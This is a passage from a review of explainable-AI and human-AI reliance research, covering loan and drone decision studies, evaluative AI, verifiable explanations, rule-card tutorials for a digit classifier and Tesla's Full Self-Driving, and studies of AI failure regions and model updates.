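To test whether people decide better, experimenters often have them decide each case twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's recommendation. If the question has only two possible answers and the person first disagrees with the AI, one of them must be right. Two measures describe what the person does next:

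- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the AI about 30 applicants. The AI is right about 20 of them, and the officer switches to its answer on 12, so relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6. The AI is wrong about the other 10, and the officer keeps their own answer on 3, so relative self-reliance is 3/10 = 0.3. The advice has corrected 12 mistakes and caused 7, for a net gain of 5 right answers.

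An officer who always gave way would score 1 and 0 and gain ten right answers. Accuracy alone would make this officer look better, although they ignored their own judgement. Adding the two scores together also helps. Someone who gives way in 70% of disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong, scores 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. A total above 1 means the person can to some extent tell good advice from bad. The first officer's total is 0.9, slightly worse than choosing at random when to give way.

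The two scores can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People who saw examples followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis caution that researchers have done little to establish how valid such measures are across fields.

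### Loan decisions with a dashboard and three assistants

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used this two-stage design with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applicants from 11 details, such as income and credit history, and then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The participants formed five groups:

- One group got the recommendation without any explanation.
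- One had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a What-If tool.
- One had a conversation in which they picked prepared questions with buttons.
- One had an "evaluative" version of that conversation, which steered them towards the three features they had relied on in their first decision.
- One could type questions to an assistant built on GPT-4, which wrote its own replies.

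All three assistants used the same five kinds of explanation as the dashboard.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Buttons | Evaluative | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
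| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Explanations in any form made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. Relative self-reliance fell by about half with the dashboard and by four fifths with the GPT-4 assistant. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. No group reached the AI's 70% accuracy, so participants would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation.

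The conversation with buttons took 18 minutes longer than the dashboard and produced no significant difference in understanding, trust or reliance. Users of the GPT-4 assistant were less likely than dashboard users to keep a correct answer, and the features they named as important matched the model's SHAP ranking less well. The paper's abstract says the conversational interface improved understanding, but the researchers tested that hypothesis and found no support for it.

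The reliance scores are rough, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, so relative self-reliance depends on at most three decisions per person. In the group without explanations, the scores imply that people gave way to right advice 35% of the time and to wrong advice 43% of the time, yet they gave way in only 31% of disagreements overall. This is possible because the scores are averages over people, some of whom had few or no relevant cases. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan.

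### A drone study with the same numbers

A later paper, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), seems to confirm these findings with more technical users. The researchers recruited 57 people with experience of AI to audit alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. Each person judged 20 alerts, of which the system had got 14 right and six wrong. The researchers included wrong answers with high stated confidence and right answers with low stated confidence, so that participants could not rely on confidence alone. One group had no explanation, one had a dashboard, and one had a chat assistant built on the language model Llama 3.1.

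The drone paper reports that agreement rose from 0.74 without explanations to 0.86 with the dashboard and 0.89 with conversation, while relative self-reliance fell from 0.57 to 0.29 and 0.11, respectively. He and colleagues had already published the same figures for loan decisions. The averages and standard deviations for agreement, switching and both reliance measures match to the last digit, as do the test statistics, although one study compared five groups and the other three. Two separate experiments could not plausibly produce identical results. The drone paper does not cite the loan study or explain the match.

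The drone paper's reliance figures therefore should not count as a second finding. Its accuracy figures are doubtful too. They are 0.74 for the dashboard and 0.71 for conversation, which differ from the loan results, but the standard deviations and the test statistic are again identical. In the remaining results, the participants' ratings, conversation scored slightly higher on usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and understanding (3.78 against 3.68).

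### Looking for a model's errors

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closest to testing whether conversation helps people find the limits of a model's competence. Their model predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. They deliberately trained it on too little data so that it learned implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. A person with common sense could notice these patterns and correct for them.

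All 42 participants had a dashboard with plots of how each feature affected the prediction. Half could also question an assistant based on an OpenAI language model, while the other half could read written questions and answers. They practised on 16 cases, eight of which the prediction model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback or help, and answered questions about how the prediction model behaved and where it went wrong.

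| | Conversation | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model |
| Questions about the model's behaviour | 50% right | 47% right | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it errs | 34% right | 31% right | 17% by guessing |

Both groups beat the model, but none of the differences between them was statistically significant. Participants made only modest use of the available help, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the result much. But with about 21 people in each group, the data are still compatible with conversation having an advantage of about ten percentage points on the questions about errors.

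The study also does not show why people beat the model. They may have learned its weaknesses from the plots or the feedback, or just used what they already knew about cycling in the wind. The researchers plan a larger study that varies the explanations, the help and the feedback separately.

### Five people in healthcare

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) had clinicians, students and public health researchers use both a chat assistant and a dashboard to examine a model that predicts heart disease. They recruited ten people but discarded half the responses, mainly because participants appeared to have used AI to answer. With five people left, the results can only suggest what to test next.

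One question was which feature had contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. Four of the five answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most to the model in general, because the dashboard showed the local and global rankings next to each other. The assistant avoided this confusion by answering about the patient under discussion.

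The chat also created a new misunderstanding. When asked what kind of model made the predictions, one participant named Gemini, the language model that ran the chat, but a small decision tree made all the predictions. Someone who confuses the two might judge the tree's medical reliability by how well Gemini writes.

Participants found the assistant easier to use and clearer than the dashboard, typically by two points on a five-point scale, but trusted the two equally. All three interviewees wanted a tool that combined them. One thought a dashboard looked more professional in a clinic.

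### Why explanations persuade people

One possible cause of over-reliance is that fluent answers sound right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people tended to believe plausible written explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. The loan study is consistent with this, since the GPT-4 assistant wrote the most natural replies and its users showed the lowest self-reliance. But those users could also type their own questions and spent the longest on the task, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

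*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examines the effect of written explanations separately for right and wrong AI advice. Adding the explanations improved appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but their effect on whether people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The improvement may not reflect better judgement, because when an AI is usually right, simply following it more often can raise appropriate reliance.

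True background facts may make a bad model seem more plausible. In *Enhancing Model Transparency*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 32 participants a model trained on reversed labels, so that it predicted death for the Titanic passengers most likely to survive. The chat system could add background facts, such as that women had priority for the lifeboats. Participants who asked for these facts rated the model's decisions as more plausible than the others did (3.4 out of 5 compared with 2.4), although the researchers had expected the facts to expose the broken model. Only five ratings came from people who had asked, and the difference was not statistically significant.

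Another possible cause is that people ask too little. Feustel's participants requested about two explanations per conversation, and asked for background facts in only 44% of the conversations where these were available. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) suggests that people who believe an AI is usually right see little point in reading its explanations, and that optimism leads people to avoid information about risks and failures. If so, the users who most need to hear about the limits of an AI's competence may be the least likely to ask. But asking too little can't fully explain the over-reliance, because it rose even when He and colleagues required their participants to look at at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation.

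The illusion of explanatory depth may also play a part. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it, found that people feel they know how a zip or a bicycle works but become much less confident when they have to explain it in detail. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in users of explainable AI. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), they found that users who had seen understandable explanations felt that they understood the model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

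He and colleagues think this illusion probably caused the over-reliance in their loan study, but their evidence is indirect. Participants who felt they understood the system better also tended to over-rely on it, but general trust in technology might explain both. The researchers also did not ask participants to explain the model and then rate their understanding again. In the income experiment, the interactive group predicted the model's behavior better than the static group but did not feel that they understood it better, so users may misjudge their understanding both when they have learned something and when they have not.

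Learners can also preserve the illusion with "knowledge shields", which Mueller and colleagues describe as arguments for keeping an oversimplified picture when evidence contradicts it. A loan officer who sees the AI refuse a good applicant might decide that it must have found a problem in the credit history. If the officer asked the AI about the refusal, its answer could easily supply such a reason.

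### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller argues that the problem with decision support that recommends an answer and then defends it begins with the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person names a possible answer and the system gives evidence for and against it, whichever answer the model favours. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could look at the evidence on both sides and then do the same for influenza. Because the system doesn't recommend an answer, the doctor is less likely to fixate on one.

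Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this idea on house prices. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and the quality of its construction, and judged whether it had sold for a low, medium or high price. The system scored each feature by its weight of evidence for a price range h:

weight of evidence = log( P(feature | h) / P(feature | not h) )

A positive score supports h and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the three price ranges are equally common, and 60% of high-priced houses, 30% of medium-priced ones and 10% of low-priced ones have excellent construction. For the high range, 60% is three times the 20% average of the other two ranges, so the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The same feature scores about −0.2 for the medium range and −1.5 for the low one.

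One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. The evaluative group made more accurate decisions than the other two. It relied less on wrong predictions than the group that saw the prediction, but it rejected right ones slightly more often. It rejected fewer right predictions than the second group.

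Participants' written reasons showed that the evaluative group drew more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge. This could be a drawback when the model has learned something false, because its evidence will then be false too. Le and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that treats dense hair as strong evidence. A clinician should ignore that evidence, but has to know enough about skin cancer to see why.

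The evaluative conversation tested by He and colleagues showed no benefit, but it was a much weaker version of evaluative AI. Participants still saw the AI's recommendation, and the assistant only directed them to the features they had already chosen. A fair test would have to hide the recommendation. Evaluative AI also demands more effort from users. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes it as best suited to important decisions by experts who have time to explore the options, and Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions on a large scale.

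Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) tried another way to make people think, by turning explanations into questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, 204 participants judged whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. The AI asked them whether a conclusion followed from its premise instead of telling them that it did not. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed reasoning than people who got ordinary explanations or no help. But the AI in this study was always right, so the result doesn't show whether questions help people resist bad advice.

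### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler account of why most explanations disappoint, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The paper's standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

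Their main example is a maze. The AI states that there is a path from the entrance to the exit, and a person who wants to check this without help has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and quickly see whether it runs into a wall. Computer science has a large class of similar problems, where finding a solution may take a very long time but checking one is quick. Checking the drawn path can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, because the maze may have another path that works.

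A SHAP score can show a loan officer that the model gave weight to an applicant's income, but it gives the officer no way to check whether the applicant will repay. Weights that match the officer's expectations may only confirm a bias, and when they don't match, the officer often finds it easier to explain the difference away than to reject the recommendation.

Fok and Weld classified 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five results with such explanations showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three the AI's recommendation and confidence score achieved it without any explanation. Two of the five successes used interactive explanations, in which people questioned a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations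 allowed verification, and most of the failures used feature attributions, which may have other faults.

Their claim is about single decisions. They accept that an explanation of the model's reasoning may help someone debug it or predict how well it will handle new kinds of cases, which is closer to learning its competence envelope. But a person who can verify each answer needs to know less about the envelope. The maze-solver, for example, can follow the drawn path without knowing which kinds of maze the AI gets wrong.

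Looking at the evidence may work in a similar way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the evidence behind its advice more reported relying on it less. The correlations were small, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to check the evidence.

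Jessica Hullman reaches a related conclusion from decision theory in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a summary of her work with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. Most explanations are computed from the details of a case and the model's output, so a perfectly rational person who knew how those details relate to the right answer would gain nothing from the explanation. Real people can still gain if it helps them notice something they had missed in the case. The same applies to a conversation, which repackages the explanations on the dashboard.

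Hullman therefore recommends calculating, before an experiment, how much better a perfect decision-maker could do with the details of each case than without them. If the details would hardly improve the decisions, no explanation could have helped, and a null result is uninformative. The loan study's accuracy figures come without this benchmark, so it is hard to know how much improvement was possible with the 11 details.

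### What separates the gains from the null results

The studies that favoured conversation gave people different tasks from the ones that did not.

| Study | What participants had to do | Effect of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Find results about a model | Large gain |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Predict the model's outputs | Gain |
| Barbu and colleagues | Find results about a model | Gain on some questions, with five people |
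| He and colleagues | Decide when to follow the AI | No gain, and more over-reliance with GPT-4 |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Correct a model's errors and say where it makes them | No clear difference |

In the first three studies, participants had to find out what the model did or would do. The explanation system contained this information, and conversation gave them a quicker or more orderly way to get it. In the last two studies, participants had to judge whether the model was right. None of the five kinds of explanation in the loan study included the AI's mistakes, so participants could have asked about every applicant without learning which kinds of applicant it misjudged. The healthcare assistant could list patients whom the model had misclassified, but none of the set questions required this.

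The experiments also compared conversation with different alternatives. Conversation did best against a long report and a dashboard with many tabs, both easy to get lost in. In Kruschel's experiment, both groups had the same plots, and the written answers covered topics users had often asked about in earlier tests. Good written answers may leave little for an assistant to add.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, would object that these experiments hardly tested conversation. They argue that researchers treat conversation as a way to deliver a finished explanation, and neglect timing, the repair of misunderstandings and the history of the exchange. They imagine a student who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same explanation each time, whereas a human tutor would try another approach. Moore and Swartout's system could already switch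 strategies in 1989, but the button-based systems in the income and loan studies offered only a menu of fixed questions.

Better repair would still not tell people when the model is wrong. Mathur and Desai warn that a reply that smoothly uses the user's earlier remarks can encourage too much trust. In their example, a travel assistant justifies its choice of destination by mentioning the user's child and love of the outdoors, but the user cannot tell whether either affected the choice. Participants in the bike study had a better way to find out when the model was wrong, because they saw the true number of rentals after every practice case.

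## Teaching people where a classifier fails: rule cards and practice

In the bike study, people learned about the model's errors one case at a time. The *XAI Discovery Platform* instead shows thousands of an image classifier's outputs beside the correct answers, so users can look for patterns in the mistakes. It is part of XAITK, a software toolkit that came out of DARPA's Explainable AI programme. The platform's two demonstrations cover handwritten digits and about 50 types of aircraft.

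The platform offers no explanations of its own. A user might look at the zeros that the classifier read as sixes, notice that many have a gap in the loop, and suspect that the gap causes the error. The user can then check by looking for zeros with a gap that the classifier read correctly. For each picture, the platform needs the right answer and the classifier's ranking of its ten most likely labels, so that users can search for pictures with similar errors.

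Because the platform includes the right answers, users can explore the limits of the classifier's competence, but only for the kinds of picture already in the collection. The developers tested the platform on collections of 2,000 to 5,000 pictures and suggest sampling from larger ones, though a sample could leave out rare errors.

### From a pattern to a rule card

Finding a pattern in a classifier's failures takes time and judgement, but one person can find it and teach it to everyone else. Cognitive tutorials are based on this idea. ShadowBox Training's *AIQ* (2021) describes them as up-front tutorials that give users a better mental model of an AI system. Mueller and colleagues want such tutorials to cover failures as well as successes, and warn that randomly chosen examples may not help at all. A tutorial can be, for example, a walkthrough, an exercise in causing errors, or a problem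 followed by an expert's solution.

In *Explicit Rule Learning*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Shane Mueller, Linja (2023) developed and tested one form of cognitive tutorial. The learner first studies a one-page rule card. The table shows what Linja worked out for a rule about zeros.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | If someone draws a 0 without closing the loop, the classifier often reads it as a 6 |
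| Possible reason | An open loop looks more like the sixes in the training data than the zeros |
| Examples | Zeros that fit the rule and zeros that do not |
| Reliability | The classifier read 78 of 100 open zeros as 6, and 60 of 100 closed zeros as 0 |

The learner then practices by predicting how the classifier will label a new digit. After each prediction, the software shows whether they were right, which rule applied, and why.

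To find the rules, Linja chose four pairs of digits that the classifier confused, such as 0 and 6, and compared its successes and errors side by side. Each pair yielded two to five patterns. For each pattern, Linja counted the classifier's errors on 100 digits with the feature and 100 without it, then kept the two strongest patterns per pair, which made eight rules. Another rule is that the classifier often mistakes a 4 with a closed top for a 9. Linja did this by hand, though software can also search for such rules.

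Most people can read a handwritten digit, so someone who sees a zero and predicts that the classifier will label it "6" is predicting an error. The income experiment did not ask people to predict errors.

### Four experiments with handwritten digits

Linja tested psychology students at Michigan Technological University online. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a fairly simple model that separates classes with straight boundaries. Each student received a different kind of training for each of the four pairs of digits and predicted the classifier's output for 32 test digits per pair. The classifier was right on half of the test digits, so guessing would score about 50%.

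| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 58 | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| No training | – | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples of successes | 51% | – | – | – |
| Examples of errors | 56% | – | – | – |
| Examples of both | 55–56% | 69% | 81% | – |
| Card only | – | – | – | 85% |
| Practice only | – | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Card and practice | – | 73% | 92% | 91% |

In Study 1, students saw 40 examples for each pair but no rules. Students who saw only successes performed at chance, while seeing errors helped slightly. Adding successes to the errors made no further difference, and neither did the order of the examples. Students had to work out for themselves what the misread digits had in common, and Linja did not ask them what they concluded.

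Examples can also make people more tolerant of errors. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) tested explanations that showed similar cases alongside a digit classifier's output, in two experiments with a total of 349 people. With these explanations, people judged the classifier's wrong labels to be more correct. Those examples justified single outputs, whereas Linja's were meant to teach a pattern, but both results suggest that people do not reliably learn about a classifier's weaknesses just by looking at cases.

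From Study 2 on, students scored higher with rules and practice than with examples, but it is less clear which part of the training was responsible. Although the "practice only" students did not see the rule card, the feedback after each digit told them the rule, so they got the rule, practice and feedback together. Students in the examples condition got none of these.

Study 4 tested the card by itself. Students scored 85% after reading it, 11 points more than with no training. In Study 3, which used the same digit pairs and similar test material, examples alone had added eight points. The card's advantage over examples is therefore about three points, but this compares different groups of students. The card also contained examples, so the studies did not compare words alone with pictures alone.

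Practice added little to the card in Study 4. Students scored higher with both than with the card alone, but the score for practice alone did not differ significantly from either. Mueller and colleagues expect a good explanation to spare people much of the slow learning by trial and error. The 85% score for the card fits this, because students only had to keep each card on screen for a minute.

### How far the scores carry over to ordinary use

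The scores rose from one study to the next, but so did the scores without training, from 65% in Study 2 to 73% in Study 3, which better teaching cannot explain. Between the two studies, Linja reworded the instructions, removed digits that appeared in both the training and the test, and replaced ambiguous ones. These changes probably made the test easier or clearer, so it is fairer to compare scores within a study. In Study 3, the card and practice added 19 points to the score without training, and examples added eight. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because there were only about 45 students, all of similar age and from one university.

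One of Linja's changes was to use only test digits that fit exactly one rule. Outside the laboratory, a digit may fit no rule, or fit two that lead to different predictions. Two rules per pair could leave many of the classifier's errors unexplained, and the studies did not measure how many. The scores therefore show how well students applied a rule when one was relevant, but not how much of the competence envelope the rules describe.

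The test digits also followed the rules more closely than digits normally do, because Linja had replaced those that did not fit. Someone who applied the rule about zeros perfectly to the 200 zeros that Linja counted, predicting "0" for every closed loop and "6" for every open one, would be right on 60 + 78 = 138 of them, or 69%. Students averaged 92% across the four pairs in Study 3, though the other rules may be more reliable than this one.

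Linja also raised the share of errors. The classifier identified 89.2% of digits correctly, but Linja chose the material so that it was correct on about half and told students to assume this. As with the fox pictures, the higher share of errors makes the test more sensitive. In ordinary use, however, someone who always expected the classifier to be right would score 89.2%. If trained students kept their score of 91% on ordinary digits, they would beat this by less than two points.

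The higher share of errors may also affect the figures on the card. According to Linja's count, the classifier misread 40% of closed zeros and at least 78% of open ones. At those rates, it would misread at least 40% of all zeros, almost four times its average error rate. That is possible, but the zeros may have come from a collection with extra errors, as the test digits did.

Suppose that half the zeros in that collection were errors, and that in ordinary use the classifier misreads zeros at its average rate of 10.8%. The odds of an error then need correcting:

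odds in ordinary use = odds on the card × (0.108 / 0.892)

For an open zero, the odds on the card are 78/22, or about 3.5. The correction reduces them to 0.43, a probability of 30%. For a closed zero, the probability falls from 40% to about 7%. An open zero is still about four times as likely to be misclassified as a closed one, so it is worth checking. But a user who followed the card and expected a "6" for every open zero would be wrong about 70% of the time.

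### Rules from Tesla drivers' complaints

For Study 5, Linja applied the method to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Despite its name, it only assists the driver, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla released a test version to a limited number of drivers in October 2021. Linja had no access to the software or a car that used it, so Linja drew the rules from what those drivers posted on social media in the first six weeks.

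Linja and two colleagues had already divided the posts into 273 statements and sorted them by problem. The most common problem, with 71 statements, was that the car used the wrong lane or did not stay in its lane. The next most common were unexpected stopping or slowing (43), a jerky ride (22), and timid behaviour at junctions (20). Linja favoured problems that were common or dangerous and that revealed something general about how the software worked. Two of the four rules chosen were about lanes and two were about timid behaviour, such as failing to move off after a stop sign, so unexpected stopping did not get its own card.

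One rule is that the car will probably drive down the middle of a residential road without painted lane lines, possibly because it treats the kerbs as the edges of its lane. If another vehicle approaches, the driver may have to take control and steer right.

This rule has no measured error rate. To get one, Linja would have had to drive a Tesla along many roads with and without lines, in different towns, and record what it did each time. The posts cannot replace these tests, because people have more reason to write about a surprising manoeuvre than about an ordinary drive. The cards therefore used a green, yellow or red traffic light that combined how likely a failure was with how dangerous it was. A rare but deadly failure and a common but harmless one might both get a yellow light, although a driver should prepare for them differently.

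The participants were 47 students with driving licences who had never driven a self-driving car. Each learned two of the four rules from cards and eight practice videos. Then they watched 12 test videos, three for each rule, most of them clips that Tesla drivers had put on YouTube. Each video lasted about 15 to 25 seconds and froze at some point, and the student wrote down what they thought the car would do next.

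Students scored 30% higher on the rules they had learned than on the other two, and the difference was statistically significant. Half the students learned the lane rules and half learned the others, so the gain is unlikely to be due to one pair of rules being easier. Two people marked the written answers separately and agreed on 92% of them.

The videos made the task easier than driving. Where a scene was ambiguous, Linja added text or outlined the relevant part of the screen. The video also froze when students had to make a prediction, while a driver has to notice a missing lane line without help. Students had to predict the car's next action, not their own, so the study shows that they could better anticipate certain failures, but not that they would take over in time. Linja acknowledges that tests in a real Tesla would be more robust.

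### What happened to trust

Students also filled in a trust questionnaire before the training, after it, and after the test. The dissertation describes the rating scale once as running from 1 to 6 and elsewhere as having five points. In both descriptions, higher numbers mean more trust.

| Average rating | Before training | After training | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 3.07 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
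| Reliability and competence | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.55 |
| Understanding and predictability | 3.11 | 3.23 | 2.99 |
| Intentions of the developers | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.47 |

After the training, students rated the car as less reliable but slightly more predictable, which is sensible given that they had learned about specific failures. Both ratings then fell after the test, which included two rules that students had not learned and showed them that the car could fail in ways their cards did not cover. Some told Linja that the questions on these rules had surprised them, although the instructions had mentioned that such questions would appear.

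The overall decline was statistically significant, but no group answered the questionnaire three times without training. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline came from the cards and how much from the test, or from thinking about the car's faults for 45 minutes. Linja cites earlier research in which trust recovered after people saw a system succeed, but did not follow the students long enough to see whether their trust recovered.

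Lower trust is justified on unmarked roads, but the questionnaire asked about the car in general, so we can't tell whether students lost trust only where the rules applied. The students may have come to underestimate the car, as users underestimated the AI in He and colleagues' debugging exercise. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, trust in the classifier also fell once its error rate rose above 4%, even though it was still right most of the time.

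Students who learned more may have lost less trust, but the evidence is weak. During the training, average trust fell by 0.04 among those who later scored above average on the test and by 0.36 among those who scored below average. Linja found no significant relationship between test scores and trust.

Linja also interviewed 13 of the students and asked them to imagine they were buying a car with this software. Five were less likely to buy one after the training, four were more likely, and four had not changed their minds. Most found the training helpful. When asked where they would look for such training, the students mentioned Tesla's own material most often. As Linja points out, a company has little interest in advertising its product's failures. Experienced drivers in a related study mostly learned from one another, so Tesla's material may be the wrong place for new drivers to look.

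### When the software changes

A rule card describes one version of a system. Tesla retrains its software on data from the cars that use it, and the cards were based on complaints from a six-week period in 2021, so some of the rules may have been out of date by the time students learned them.

If an update fixes the problem with unmarked roads, a driver who still follows the old card will take control unnecessarily, which is usually safe. An update that introduces a new failure is worse, because the driver has no card for it and may be too relaxed in a situation the car used to handle well. An update can therefore disrupt how a person works with a system even if it makes the system more accurate overall.

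Linja suggests a card for such changes that would show the old behaviour next to the new one and help people unlearn what no longer applies. Linja thinks this would take little work because the original analysis only needs revising. That is plausible for the digit classifier, since the right answers do not change and someone can run the new version on the same 200 zeros and repeat the count. But those zeros would not reveal a new problem with sevens, so someone would also have to search the rest of the collection.

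For the car, somebody would have to gather new complaints, which drivers can make only after they have encountered the new failure on the road. Linja took just under six weeks from first looking at the software to finishing the training material. If updates came more often than that, cards made this way would always be out of date.

Linja also proposes that experienced users could skip the practice and learn a change from the card alone, because they can fit it into what they already know. None of the five studies tested this, since all the participants were beginners. Experienced drivers have also had months to get used to the old behaviour, so reading a card may not be enough to change their habits.

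Cards for language models can go out of date too. Linja drafted sample rules for several other products but did not measure how reliable they were. One advised ChatGPT users to break up complex questions, because the system would otherwise treat each part separately and lose the larger context. Later models routinely handle long tasks with many parts, so a user who still followed this rule would be working around a weakness that has largely gone. Each card could include the software version it describes and a few test cases, so that users could check whether the rule still holds.

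## Finding the regions of failure automatically and teaching them to users

Linja worked out the rules for the digit and Tesla cards by hand. Software can search for failure regions much faster, but people still have to learn what it finds. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to investigate what makes some regions easier to learn than others.

### A game about when the AI errs

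In the game, objects of different shapes, sizes and colours move along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it, or press "compute" to get the right answer for no reward. Accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The rule for defects is random, so players can't learn to spot defects themselves. To make money, they have to use the feedback after each round to learn when Marvin is wrong.

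If Marvin is right about some kind of object with probability p, accepting its answers has a positive expected payoff when 4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8. With these payoffs, the tolerated error rate t is 0.2.

One player had a Marvin that was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. The player learned to override it on small red circles, but then accepted its answers on small blue ones and lost money. Most of the player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds, before they worked out that colour did not matter.

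Bansal and colleagues varied how simple the failure region was to describe. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. However, they earned more when a single combination included another feature, as in "small red squares", because Marvin then made fewer errors.

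The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin failed. When all its errors fell inside the region, more players made the best choice as the game went on, even if Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects there. When it failed on 85% of objects inside the region and 15% outside, the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half. The evidence was more confusing in this version, but players also had less to gain from learning, because accepting Marvin's answers outside the region earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per object instead of 4.

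Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, which may have removed some people who tried to learn the region and failed. Still, the result suggests why a written rule can help. Linja's digit classifier misread many closed zeros as well as most open ones, and a person would struggle to find that pattern from feedback alone.

People who know a failure region can sometimes avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted failures in an AI that fought battles in a strategy game. One version stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could lure the enemy out of that corner. The researchers suggest that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more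 capable but less predictable one.

### When an update moves the errors

In a companion study, Bansal and colleagues found that a human-AI team can do worse after an update to a more accurate model if the new model fails where the old one succeeded. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of that study, treats the user's mental model as a record of which inputs they trust the AI to get right. An update changes the AI's errors without changing this record.

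The researchers measured the compatibility of an update by the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

The fox classifier gets only 50 of the 150 night pictures right. Its user, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 97% accuracy by overriding it on all 150. The table shows three possible updates, each of which raises the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 94%.

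| Update | C | Team accuracy if the user still overrides at night |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes all 100 night errors but fails on all 60 day pictures with snow | 840/900 = 0.93 | 91% |
| Fixes 40 night errors and adds none | 900/900 = 1 | 97% |
| Fixes 90 night errors but fails on the 50 night pictures it had right | 850/900 = 0.94 | 97% |

The snow update lowers the team's accuracy by six points because the user trusts the classifier by day and has no reason to check pictures with snow. The last update has almost the same score but does no harm, since the user ignores the classifier at night. The score counts every answer that an update changes from right to wrong equally, whether or not anyone was relying on it.

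The snow update is also the best of the three once the user adapts. If they override the classifier in snow and trust it at night, the team gets about 988 pictures right. A developer who insists on high compatibility may therefore give up an improvement that a short lesson would have made usable.

Developers can discourage new errors by penalizing them during training. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes another approach for classifiers that have to learn new classes. It defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Flips become more likely as the margins of the old classes shrink, meaning that the correct label's score exceeds the others by less. Preserving those margins reduces flips but may make the classifier worse at the new classes.

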